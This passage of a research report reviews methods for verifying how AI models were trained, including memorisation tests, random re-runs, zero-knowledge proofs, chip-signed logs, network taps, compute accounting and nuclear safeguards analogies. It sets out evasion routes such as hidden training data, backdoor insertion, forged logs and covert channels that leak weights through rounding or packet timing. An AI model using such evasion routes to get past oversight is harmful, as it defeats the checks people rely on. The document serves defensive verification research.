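The jumps also limit how much data the developer can have secretly left out. Consider the lowest tenth of jumps among the validation documents. A document that the developer left out behaves like a validation document, so it has a 10% chance of falling in that range. If the developer left out a share κ of a segment, at least κ × 10% of the declared documents should fall there, which gives:

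κ ≤ share of declared documents in the low range / share of validation documents in the low range

If 2% of the declared documents are in the low range, the developer left out at most 0.02 / 0.10 = 20% of the segment. It may have left out nothing, so a high upper bound is only a reason to re-run the segment.

### Results on GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text for 18,000 steps, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested three Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1 billion weights. EleutherAI, the research group that made Pythia, had published the models' checkpoints and the exact order of their training data.

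On GPT-2, the limit on missing data distinguished honest segments from ones that lacked 5%, 50% or 95% of their declared data, using only 1% of the data for the test. The limit was tight for the two larger Pythia models but not for the smallest. Transcripts that joined two different runs showed an abnormally large change in the weights at the join, and the model after the join had not memorised the data from before it. Checkpoints that had not come from training lacked the usual memorisation pattern.

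Undeclared extra data was harder to find, because a verifier can't test for memorisation of documents that the verifier doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text to one GPT-2 segment, or 5% more data from the code-sharing site GitHub, the memorisation test did not detect it. The weights did move further than in neighbouring segments, and re-running the segment exposed the addition. A developer that hid agentic data in a supposed predictor's training would be adding data in this way, so for the exemption, re-running segments matters more than the tests that need less computation.

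The tests that don't re-run training use as little as 1.3% of the original training compute (4 × 1% × 1/3). They calculate the loss on four samples, each the size of 1% of the data, and calculating a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text. Re-running one of the 18 GPT-2 training segments would add about 5.6%.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection, as would very small direct changes to the weights. Either could be enough to insert a backdoor. Misreported training settings might also disguise a larger change. Near the end of training, memorisation remained clear in the largest Pythia model but was weaker in the smallest, which is unfortunate because developers usually fine-tune last. The paper does not report a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for the complete protocol.

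### How many segments to re-run

Suppose 1% of the segments in a transcript are false and a re-run always exposes a false one. Each random check has a 99% chance of landing on an accurate segment, so 300 checks find at least one false segment with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If a re-run exposes a false segment only half the time, each check has a 0.5% chance of exposing one. The probability for 300 checks then falls to 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%, and the verifier needs roughly 600 checks to get back to 95%.

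| Chance that a re-run exposes a false segment | 100 checks | 300 checks | 600 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 63% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Half the time | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| One time in ten | 10% | 26% | 45% |

These figures assume that the misses are unrelated. If there is a 50% chance that the developer has found a method that fools every re-run, the verifier's chance of success after 300 checks is about 48%, and further checks cannot raise it above 50%. The figures also assume that the developer must falsify 1% of the segments. With a single false segment among 100,000, 300 checks would miss it 99.7% of the time.

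Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested this arithmetic on three kinds of small network, none much larger than 500,000 weights. They fabricated 10%, 30% or 50% of a training run and re-ran ten random segments of 50 steps each. The formula predicts that at most 35%, 3% and 0.1% of the fabricated runs should pass, respectively. The measured pass rates were 31% to 49%, 2% to 4%, and 0%.

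Most of the excess at 10% was due to chance in the sampling, but one run passed for a more worrying reason. In one of the 50-step segments that the verifier checked, the network had really trained for the first 35 steps. The resulting error was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65. The tolerance was this loose because the network, an image classifier, does not give exactly repeatable results on a graphics processor.

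Nguyen and colleagues also report false alarms, so we can calculate likelihood ratios. For the image classifiers, their full procedure rejected 53% of runs in which a tenth of the training was fabricated and 4.4% of honest runs. A rejection is therefore about 12 times as likely for a fabricated run as for an honest one, and would raise a 20% suspicion of fabrication to 75%. An acceptance has a ratio of about 0.49 and would lower the same 20% suspicion to 11%. The false-alarm rate rests on only six rejections among 135 honest runs. None of the forgers adapted their methods to the test.

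Some researchers expect sampling to work mainly as a deterrent. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which applies spot checks to commercial fine-tuning, calculates a 65% chance of detection if 10% of 1,000 blocks are false and the customer checks ten. It argues that a single detection would permanently destroy trust. Ending trust after one detection would be harsh if the verifier's tests also reject honest runs. Choi and colleagues suggest re-running a suspicious segment several times to see whether the declared checkpoint is still an outlier.

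### Keeping the developer from preparing for the check

The sampling arithmetic fails if the developer knows which segments the verifier will choose. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, the trainer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its saved states before the random draw. The trainer can later reveal those states but cannot change them. Nguyen and colleagues warn against drawing a fixed number of segments gradually during training, because once the developer has seen the last draw, it can fabricate the rest of the run without risk.

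A commitment shows only that nobody has altered the record since the developer committed to it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that stores fingerprints of the dataset and weights as training proceeds, but notes that these checks do not establish whether the training ran correctly. Plausible statistics in a log do not establish this either. Nguyen and colleagues trained several detectors to recognise abnormal training statistics, such as the size of each update. When a fabricated record reused statistics from genuine training, the detectors ranked it as more suspicious than an honest record at most 56% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

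The verifier must also make sure that the segments belong to one run. It can compare fingerprints, which takes little computation, to confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the submitted model. However, two runs could still be joined inside a single segment, and Baker and colleagues note that random checks would rarely hit such a join. The verifier would therefore need Choi and colleagues' tests of the change in weights, which take little enough computation to apply to every segment.

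These checks require suitable chips and full access to the developer's data, code and weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, though they call this "a tall order".

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids some of that difficulty by checking the run on the developer's own machines while it trains. The software takes a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, repeats a random 1% of the updates, and writes the results to a signed record. For a language model with 2 billion weights, these checks increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The software reliably detected added data, which Choi and colleagues' memorisation test had missed. Because each update has a 1% chance of being checked, a developer that falsified 300 updates would again face about a 95% chance of detection,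 however long the run was.

The fast version relies on a disguised program on the developer's machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour or modify it unnoticed. This assumption may be reasonable for academic research, their main intended use, but a state would have far more resources to attack the program. Signatures from secure hardware might be more reliable.

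### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The developer could use one to prove that particular code and data had produced a set of weights without showing the code, data or weights, which would remove the need for a trusted data centre. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that checking a cryptographic proof of a computation usually takes much less computing power than repeating the computation. Most of the computing power goes into producing the proof.

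Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) judge in *zkLLMPoT* that proving every step of a large language model's training is impractical with current techniques. They cite Kaizen, a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that speed, proving as many steps as Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run contained would take about 188 days. The method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) is faster because it covers only the small add-on that LoRA trains.

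In a third paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that much larger proofs are feasible. They review the existing systems, which have not gone beyond about 13 billion weights, and propose a different design.

| System | What it proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL, cited by Liu and Sharma | One full training step | 10 million weights | Under 1 second |
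| Kaizen, cited by Liang and colleagues | One full training step | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA step | Language model | About 17 to 31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA, cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | One LoRA step | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the parts covered |

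The encouraging result in the last row is for a different kind of claim. In zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts it. This stops the developer from swapping or adjusting the model after seeing the test. The proof shows nothing about how the developer trained the model, so in the example it would be a secure form of artifact inspection.

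Frontier models are much larger than any in the table and take an enormous number of steps to train. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion to prove.

Their own design avoids most of that overhead by proving only a sample of the calculations. During training, the developer would publish fingerprints of intermediate results, while a separate device recorded traffic between the machines. The auditor would later pick random entries from those results, and the developer would prove in zero knowledge that they were correct. If at least 1% of the entries in a result were wrong, a check of 4,605 entries would miss the error with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The developer could also commit in advance to limits such as a maximum amount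 of compute or no reinforcement-learning phase, and each proof would confirm that the run was still within those limits. A commitment to no reinforcement learning is close to what the exemption for predictors requires.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029. Nobody has built the whole system. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token and are common among the most advanced models.

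The paper lists 13 open problems and calls one of them the riskiest: a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight) for a model with at least a million weights. It says nobody has demonstrated this, which, taken literally, conflicts with zkDL and VeriLoRA, which the paper itself describes. The claim may refer only to the floating-point arithmetic that chips perform, since earlier systems first convert the model to a simpler form of arithmetic. Either way, no zero-knowledge system available in 2026 could certify the months-long run in the example.

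### Supervised training on an agent's outputs

Even if such a proof established beyond doubt that the developer had used only supervised learning on the declared files, the model might still have learned to act as an agent. Supervised learning teaches a model to imitate text, and an agent may have written that text.

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that smaller models can gain the results of reinforcement learning by imitating a larger model. It had trained its reasoning model R1 largely through reinforcement learning, and it then used R1 to help produce about 800,000 training examples. It fine-tuned six smaller open models on these examples without any reinforcement learning. The version with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning.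 A log of the smaller models' fine-tuning could truthfully list only supervised learning, even though R1's reinforcement learning had shaped the examples.

R1's smaller relatives are only indirect evidence about agents, because solving mathematics problems differs from acting in the world. For *SWE-smith* (2025), Yang, Lieret and colleagues recorded AI agents repairing software, which involves reading files, running commands and reacting to the results. They then fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion weights on about 5,000 successful recordings, again through supervised learning alone. The resulting model fixed 40.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems. The recordings taught the model to pursue a goal over many steps, which is much closer to what the rule in the example restricts.

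A verifier that read the recordings would at least recognise an agent at work, but inspecting other datasets may not reveal everything a model can learn from them. *Subliminal Learning* (2025) shows this. Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the numbers, and it then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins. A fondness for owls is also far simpler than agency, so the experiment doesn't establish that planning skills would pass through lists of numbers.

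The verifier therefore needs to know where the data came from as well as the name of the training method. Re-running segments would not help, because the declared files did produce the declared checkpoints, so every segment would pass. A fingerprint of the dataset would only confirm that the files had not changed. Allen and colleagues point out that cryptographic proofs of origin can show that data came from a particular source but not that the source is truthful. A supplier could label an agent's recordings as ordinary text, and proof of where the developer bought them would not show whether the label was accurate.

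Data origin alone doesn't settle the question either. Any large set of recent web text probably contains some writing by AI agents, and banning all of it would disqualify almost every honest developer. Developers might also have a good reason to train the exempt predictor on records of agents, since Bengio and colleagues want it to explain and predict what agents do. The rule would need to specify how much agent-produced data is acceptable and what the model may be trained to do with it.

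For any large dataset that a model generated, the verifier would also have to check a second transcript, the one for that model's training. That model may have come from an undeclared data centre. Its outputs could be small enough to carry out on a memory stick, and the predictor's transcript would still be accurate in every detail.

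## Measuring compute: chip attestation, network monitoring and site inspection

A training transcript covers only the chips that the developer says it used. To check what the other chips were doing, the verifier needs measurements that don't depend on the developer's claims. Baker and colleagues group the possible sources of these measurements into six layers, three that use technology and three that rely on people. Each layer, if fully built, could check all four subgoals without the others, so a cheating developer would have to evade all six.

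| Layer | What it observes | What the verifier must trust | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Code, data and results on the chip | The chip's design, manufacture, secret keys and physical protection | Basic features on sale, full records of training only proposed |
| Network taps | Data passing between machines or out of the site | That no other channel exists and nobody has altered the tap | Ordinary taps on sale, versions for rival states only designed |
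| Analog sensors | Power, temperature and electromagnetic signals | The sensors, and a model of what honest work looks like | Small laboratory prototypes |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | That someone who knows will speak | Common in other fields, ready to adapt |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions and slips | That staff cannot all lie convincingly | Common in other fields, ready to adapt |
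| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can collect | The agency's sources and its honesty | In use by states |

This list omits site inspection because Baker and colleagues treat most forms of it as a supplement. In practice, though, the technical layers depend on inspections, since someone has to count the chips and check that the taps and sensors are still connected.

### Logs signed by the chip

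The proposal to make chips record evidence of training goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. Shavit proposed that the chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, occasionally log a snapshot of those weights. An inspector would later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training transcript that explained each snapshot. The two sides would then re-run parts of the transcript to check that the training it describes produces those snapshots.

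This would catch training that the developer left out of its declaration. Suppose the developer in the example secretly trained a copy of its predictor as an agent on 1,000 of its 100,000 chips. If each of those 1,000 chips logged a snapshot, an inspection of 300 random chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The developer would then have to explain weights that match no declared run. Shavit also lists, as a property a verifier could check, the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning, which is close to what the exemption requires.

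The plan needs a third element, tracking chips from the factory onwards, because a developer could otherwise train on chips that no inspector knew about. Shavit acknowledges that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Because of these chips and ordinary consumer chips, the system could not reliably detect training runs below a certain size.

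Baker and colleagues describe a more detailed version in which the chip signs a certificate for each piece of work, stating which code and data produced which result. The chip's software would have to recognise the weights and data in memory even if the developer had disguised them, and nobody has solved that problem. The developer must also be unable to throw away a certificate. One remedy is a counter in the chip that can only go up, so that if it reads 500 and the developer hands over 499 certificates, an inspector can tell that one is missing.

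Some of this technology exists. Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data and sign a statement that it did so. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety evaluations. The pilot was a form of artifact inspection and gave no evidence of how a model had been trained. Developers have also released a limited version of the signed statements as open-source software.

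The security record is poor, however. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's Confidential Computing and related technologies. A hardware flaw usually lasts as long as the chip does. Replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion. In a dispute between states, the verifier may also distrust the company that designed the chip or the factory that made it.

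Physical attacks have already undermined some attestation hardware. This matters more here than in ordinary computing because the party under suspicion, the developer, keeps the chips in its own buildings.

How far a signed log should lower suspicion therefore depends on how likely a forgery is. Suppose an honest developer always produces a clean log, and the verifier thinks a cheating one would have a 1% chance of forging one. A clean log then has a likelihood ratio of 0.01 and lowers a 20% suspicion of cheating to about 0.25%. If the chance of forgery is 30%, the same log lowers the suspicion only to about 7%. Cameras, seals and surprise inspections would make forgery less likely, because they make it harder to tamper with the chip unnoticed. Stronger cryptography would not help, since even a forged log carries a genuine signature.

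### Network taps that neither side has to trust

Other researchers have tried to avoid relying on the developer's chips by using network taps, which copy the data passing along a cable. Baker and colleagues note that taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but these taps would have to handle terabytes a second on connections that are often proprietary and hard to modify. Taps between servers would handle about a tenth as much data and reveal less. Each tap's full traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the verifier would have to store only samples. Nobody yet knows how to establish from such traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

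*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, from June 2026, moves the taps to the edge of the data centre. A device there hashes all the data entering and leaving and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the original data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the work and checks that it would have produced the same traffic.

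Both sides have reason to distrust the device. The developer, for example, might worry that it secretly sends out model weights along with the hashes. The design splits the optical fibre that leaves the tap, so the developer receives a copy of everything the verifier receives and can recompute the hashes itself. A splitter can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, which leaves little room for hidden electronics.

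The verifier might worry that the developer is hiding messages in details of its traffic, such as the timing of packets or the numbers in their headers. The device overwrites those numbers with random ones that both sides helped generate, and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

The paper estimates the costs but reports no hardware test. For 100,000 chips used only to answer users, it puts the developer's storage needs at no more than 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The paper's only speed measurement comes from a software simulation, which processed about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at a data centre's edge carries 100 gigabits a second, a speed the paper says related network devices have reached.

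A developer could still leak a substantial amount of data by hiding it in the small differences that rounding causes between repeated runs of a model. The paper estimates that this channel could carry about 0.1 bits per token. In a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. A one-gigabyte add-on, of the kind LoRA produces, would take a little over three minutes. A cluster that mostly trains models would send out far fewer tokens, so the channel would carry much less data.

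The design is also meant only to keep the results of hidden work from leaving the cluster. A developer could still train an agent inside it, and according to the paper, detecting this would require other evidence, such as taps on the internal network or an account of how chip time was used.

### A complete system on paper

Cankaya, the fingerprinting paper's first author, later described how the parts might fit together in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cankaya argues that rival states should give up on designing a complex chip that both can trust. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for nuclear inspections and, by Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Saboteurs can also alter a chip during manufacture in ways that may not be visible even under an electron microscope.

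In Cankaya's design, the developer, the verifier and a third party each supply a small computer cluster. The clusters sit in a sealed environment inside the developer's data centre, receive the same data and check the same sample of past work. A result comes out only if all three agree. Re-running the work may require fast but untrusted AI chips, so a simpler, trusted device gives such a chip the inputs but withholds the developer's claimed answer so that the chip can't copy it to pass the test.

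As of late 2026, the overview is a working draft that includes a request for experts to find its mistakes. Some components are well established; Frankfurt's stock exchange, for instance, uses 60 commercial devices to capture and timestamp its network traffic. Cankaya has built a proof-of-concept program that exactly reproduces the arithmetic of a 4-billion-weight model, which could eventually prevent leaks through rounding. Nobody has yet tested the full arrangement or built the traffic-cleaning device in the fixed circuitry that Cankaya recommends.

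A months-long training run like the one in the example would be harder to monitor than a public chatbot. A chatbot can run on a few hundred chips, and a tap around them can capture readable questions and answers. A large training run may spread across the whole cluster, where the chips constantly exchange numbers that mean little on their own. The verifier would have to enclose the entire cluster or tap its fastest internal cables, and engineers are still testing whether tapping those cables is practical.

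### Power and other physical measurements

Sensors outside the chip are easier to add to existing machines. Kimpson's current sensor detected forbidden training on one graphics processor, which shows that the approach can work in a laboratory. Verifying a data centre is usually more demanding, because the verifier must determine how much computation took place as well as what type.

Electricity use does not give a direct answer. Baker and colleagues report that an AI chip may use anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of its theoretical computing capacity, depending on the task and the software. They propose three ways to turn measurements into an account of the work:

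- Assume that the developer ran its declared work efficiently, and calculate how many chip-hours it should have taken.
- Estimate the number of calculations from the chips' power use, and compare it with the number the declared work required.
- Compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce.

All three methods have weaknesses. In training, chips often repeat calculations because that is quicker than fetching stored results, so a developer could pass off hidden work as repetition. The developer might also find a way to finish the declared work faster while imitating the expected power pattern.

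The assumption about efficiency can create large errors in either direction. Suppose the declared work would fill the whole year if the chips ran at 50% of their capacity, which is common in training. A developer that secretly reaches 52% finishes in 50/52 of the time and has 3.8% of its chip-hours free for something else. An honest developer that manages only 45% would seem to have spent just 45/50, or 90%, of its chip-hours on the declared work, so the verifier would find 10% missing although nothing was hidden. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help inefficient developers improve, perhaps with compensation, since they would otherwise keep causing false alarms.

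### Counting chips at the site

Inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers with a register, and read the electricity meters attached to the servers. Baker and colleagues add checks from nuclear inspection. Inspectors could visit during construction to look for hidden rooms, install tamper-evident cameras, and search for unmetered power cables or generators. The developer's staff would accompany them throughout, as host-country escorts have done in arms-control inspections for decades.

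Site inspection needs no new technology, and a visit gives direct evidence that chips are present. It gives very little evidence of what they have computed, because a rack that trained an agent last month looks the same as one that trained a predictor.

Finding sites the developer never declared is harder. Satellite images, including infrared ones, can reveal suspicious buildings, but a state could put a data centre underground or underwater, or spread the work over many small sites. Baker and colleagues therefore rely more on tracking chips from factory to destruction and checking the location of a random sample. This approach would be weakest for the many chips already in circulation, because inspectors would have to reconstruct their history.

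### What employees can reveal

A violation on this scale would usually involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical reports for several models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many technicians and suppliers who might notice an undeclared cluster.

Baker and colleagues propose that the developer regularly send a range of employees for interviews in a building that the verifier controls. Since all of them would go, the employer could not tell who had reported something. An employee might also expose a false declaration without knowing about any violation. For example, a technician told that a cluster stood idle in March might remember repairing it that month while it was running at full load. Agreed limits on the questions would protect the developer's secrets.

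Employees can also explain what a training run was for, which chip counts and power readings cannot show. A researcher who wrote the scoring code for reinforcement learning would know that the model was not trained only to predict.

Silence from staff is stronger evidence of compliance when more of them would know about a violation. If 20 people know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With five people, it is 23%. A careful violator would keep the group small and choose its most loyal staff, so the true chances would be lower. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over more of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could report a violation.

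National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the developer's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. Their evidence is harder for other countries to check, because an agency may refuse to reveal its source and its government may benefit from the accusation.

### The chip-hours left over

Compute accounting brings these measurements together in a subtraction:

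residual = available chip-hours − chip-hours explained by verified, declared work

A developer with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year (100,000 chips × 8,760 hours). If the verifier can account for 98% of them, about 17.5 million remain unaccounted for. That is enough to run roughly 8,100 chips for 90 days, which is within the range of "thousands of chips for multiple months" that Baker and colleagues set out to detect. If inspectors missed 2,000 chips in their count, the calculation would omit another 17.5 million chip-hours.

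Reinforcement learning can take much less compute than this. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 chip-hours to train R1-Zero and R1 and prepare their fine-tuning data. The figure excludes pre-training the base model, but a developer that copied its own finished predictor would not have to repeat that step.

| Unexplained share of 876 million chip-hours | Chip-hours | Chips running for 90 days | Projects the size of R1 |
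|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6 million | 40,600 | 596 |
| 2% | 17.5 million | 8,100 | 119 |
| 0.1% | 876,000 | 406 | 6 |
| 0.017% | 149,000 | 69 | 1 |

To rule out even one project of that size, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.98% of the chip-hours. No proposed method comes close. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's finding that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, apparently because of temperature. A verifier could correct for this regular pattern, but the variation alone is about as large as the 2% residual. Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty in deciding whether material missing from a plant's books was mismeasured or stolen.

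Leading developers have since used much more compute than R1 did. In July 2025 xAI announced that it had used its cluster of 200,000 chips for Grok 4's reinforcement learning, on a scale comparable to pre-training. A run that occupied all those chips would use 17.5 million chip-hours in less than four days. A verifier with an accurate chip count and a reliable 2% residual could therefore rule out months of hidden training on that scale, but not a smaller project that turned an existing predictor into a capable agent.

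Even the hours that appear to be explained need checking. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could declare the same work twice, or submit code full of calculations that don't affect the result, then skip them and use the time for something else. Re-running a segment would still give the declared checkpoint, so the verifier would also have to examine the code for useless calculations. Baker and colleagues consider this padding the hardest of these tricks to counter.

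A residual of zero would not show whether the developer qualifies for the exemption. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the computing power used for training or the split between training and running models, reveal little about compliance with rules this specific. An hour of reinforcement learning counts the same as an hour of training a predictor. Accounting can put an upper bound on undeclared training on the known chips, but the verifier has to examine the data and scoring code, or hear from someone who worked on them, to find out what kind of training took place in the declared hours.

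## Nuclear material accounting: testing an operator's books by measurement

The remainder in a compute account has a close counterpart in nuclear plants that handle plutonium as a powder or liquid. IAEA inspectors have visited nuclear facilities since 1962. Statisticians have developed a method for comparing an operator's books with the inspectors' own measurements, but AI verification does not yet have an equivalent.

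### MUF, D and MUF − D

About once a year, the operator measures all the plutonium on hand and compares it with the amount that should be there according to the books. The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, calls the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, it should have 600 kg left. If the operator finds only 580 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 20 kg. In a store of separate items that inspectors can count, such as fuel rods, MUF should be zero. In a plant that dissolves fuel or processes powder, some MUF is normal because every measurement has an error, which can even make MUF negative.

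The operator supplies all four numbers and could falsify any of them. Inspectors therefore measure a random sample of containers, subtract the results from the operator's declared values, and scale up the differences to the whole plant. They combine these into a total, D, adding or subtracting each difference as its quantity is added or subtracted in the MUF equation, so overstating the closing stock makes D negative. MUF − D is the inspectors' estimate of how much is missing.

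The table shows what happens, ignoring measurement error, if someone removes 20 kg from this plant.

| What the operator declares | Declared closing stock | Inspectors' figure | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true, lower stock | 580 kg | 580 kg | 20 kg | 0 | 20 kg |
| The stock before the removal | 600 kg | 580 kg | 0 | −20 kg | 20 kg |
| A figure halfway between | 590 kg | 580 kg | 10 kg | −10 kg | 20 kg |

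In the last row, the diverter has split the loss between MUF and D so that each might look like ordinary measurement error, but MUF − D still equals the full 20 kg.

*Accountancy Verification* (1996), a chapter of Avenhaus and Canty's book *Compliance Quantified*, asks whether inspectors should use the operator's data at all, since inspectors are there because the operator might falsify it. In practice they would find it hard to do without this data, because they measure only a sample and need totals from the operator, who measures everything, to scale it up. For any group of containers they haven't sampled, they use the operator's figure, so MUF − D offers no protection against false entries there. The IAEA also warns that an operator could give MUF any value by adjusting unverified entries for waste and losses.

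### How many containers to measure

The IAEA calculates the number of containers to check, n, with the formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and d is the number of containers the diverter would have to falsify. Suppose a store has 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, and a diverter empties four of them to get 8 kg. Inspectors need to check 44 containers for a 90% chance of picking at least one empty one, 16 for a 50% chance, and six for a 20% chance. The IAEA commonly uses all three detection probabilities.

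The diverter could instead take 80 g from every container. Every container the inspectors sampled would then be falsified, but they would need instruments precise enough to notice that 4% was missing. Inspectors therefore often combine quick measurements of many containers with precise measurements of a few.

Emptying a few containers also makes D erratic. If inspectors measured ten of the 100 containers, they would miss all four empty ones about 65% of the time, and D would then be zero. If they picked one of the four, they would scale up its missing 2 kg to 20 kg, although the true loss was 8 kg. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* points out that falsification increases the spread of D and MUF − D, and that their distributions can differ markedly from a normal distribution. This makes it harder to judge how well an inspection plan would perform.

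### The smallest loss that inspectors can detect

Consider a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA's benchmark for the measurement error in such a plant's balance is 1%, so one standard deviation is 80 kg. If inspectors want a false-alarm rate of 5%, they must set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. For a real loss to trigger that alarm 95% of the time, it must be another 1.645 standard deviations higher:

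smallest detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg = 263 kg

The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The detection limit is about 33 times that amount. A loss of 8 kg would trigger the alarm 6.1% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing were missing, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. If an inspector already thought there was a 20% chance that someone had taken 8 kg, an alarm would raise that to 23%, and the absence of one would lower it to 19.8%.

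Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms to improve their chance of detecting a diversion. Raising the false-alarm rate from 1%, the rate the IAEA gives as an example, to 20% would still leave the smallest loss they could detect 95% of the time at 199 kg, down from 318 kg.

These figures are for MUF alone. MUF − D protects against falsification, but it adds the inspectors' measurement errors. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, note that operators often analyse samples in a laboratory, while inspectors often use portable radiation detectors under changing conditions. The inspectors' errors can be larger than expected from the physics of their instruments. If the standard deviation of MUF − D were 160 kg,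 the detection limit would be 526 kg.

Inspectors estimate these errors partly from earlier pairs of measurements by operators and inspectors. An operator that measures badly has a larger expected error and could hide a larger loss within it. The IAEA therefore compares each plant's error with the international benchmark for that type of plant.

### Discrepancies at real plants

Published estimates for a real plant are close to the calculated limit. Lyman cites a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan. Miller put the detection limit at 246 kg, assuming a 1% error and one inventory a year. These figures imply that the plant would handle about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA's 2022 glossary still lists 1% as the benchmark error. A plant should be able to achieve that in normal operation, so a particular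 plant might do better.

Lyman doubts that inspectors can safeguard large plutonium plants, and he collected cases in which the books did not balance. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. The operator, PNC, could measure the stuck powder from outside with an uncertainty of about 15%, or roughly 10 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the equipment, the measurement could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the sealed work boxes and recover the powder, but PNC refused until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. PNC then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg, which could still be more than one significant quantity.

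A reprocessing plant at the same site had a larger discrepancy. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged a cumulative difference of 206 kg between the plutonium that the plant should have received and the amount it had measured. Japan later attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to discarded fuel casings and 29 kg to radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Lyman questions how anyone could have calculated such precise figures when plutonium in waste is so hard to measure. The case shows how much an explanation can depend on entries that inspectors can't easily check, though none of this is evidence of diversion.

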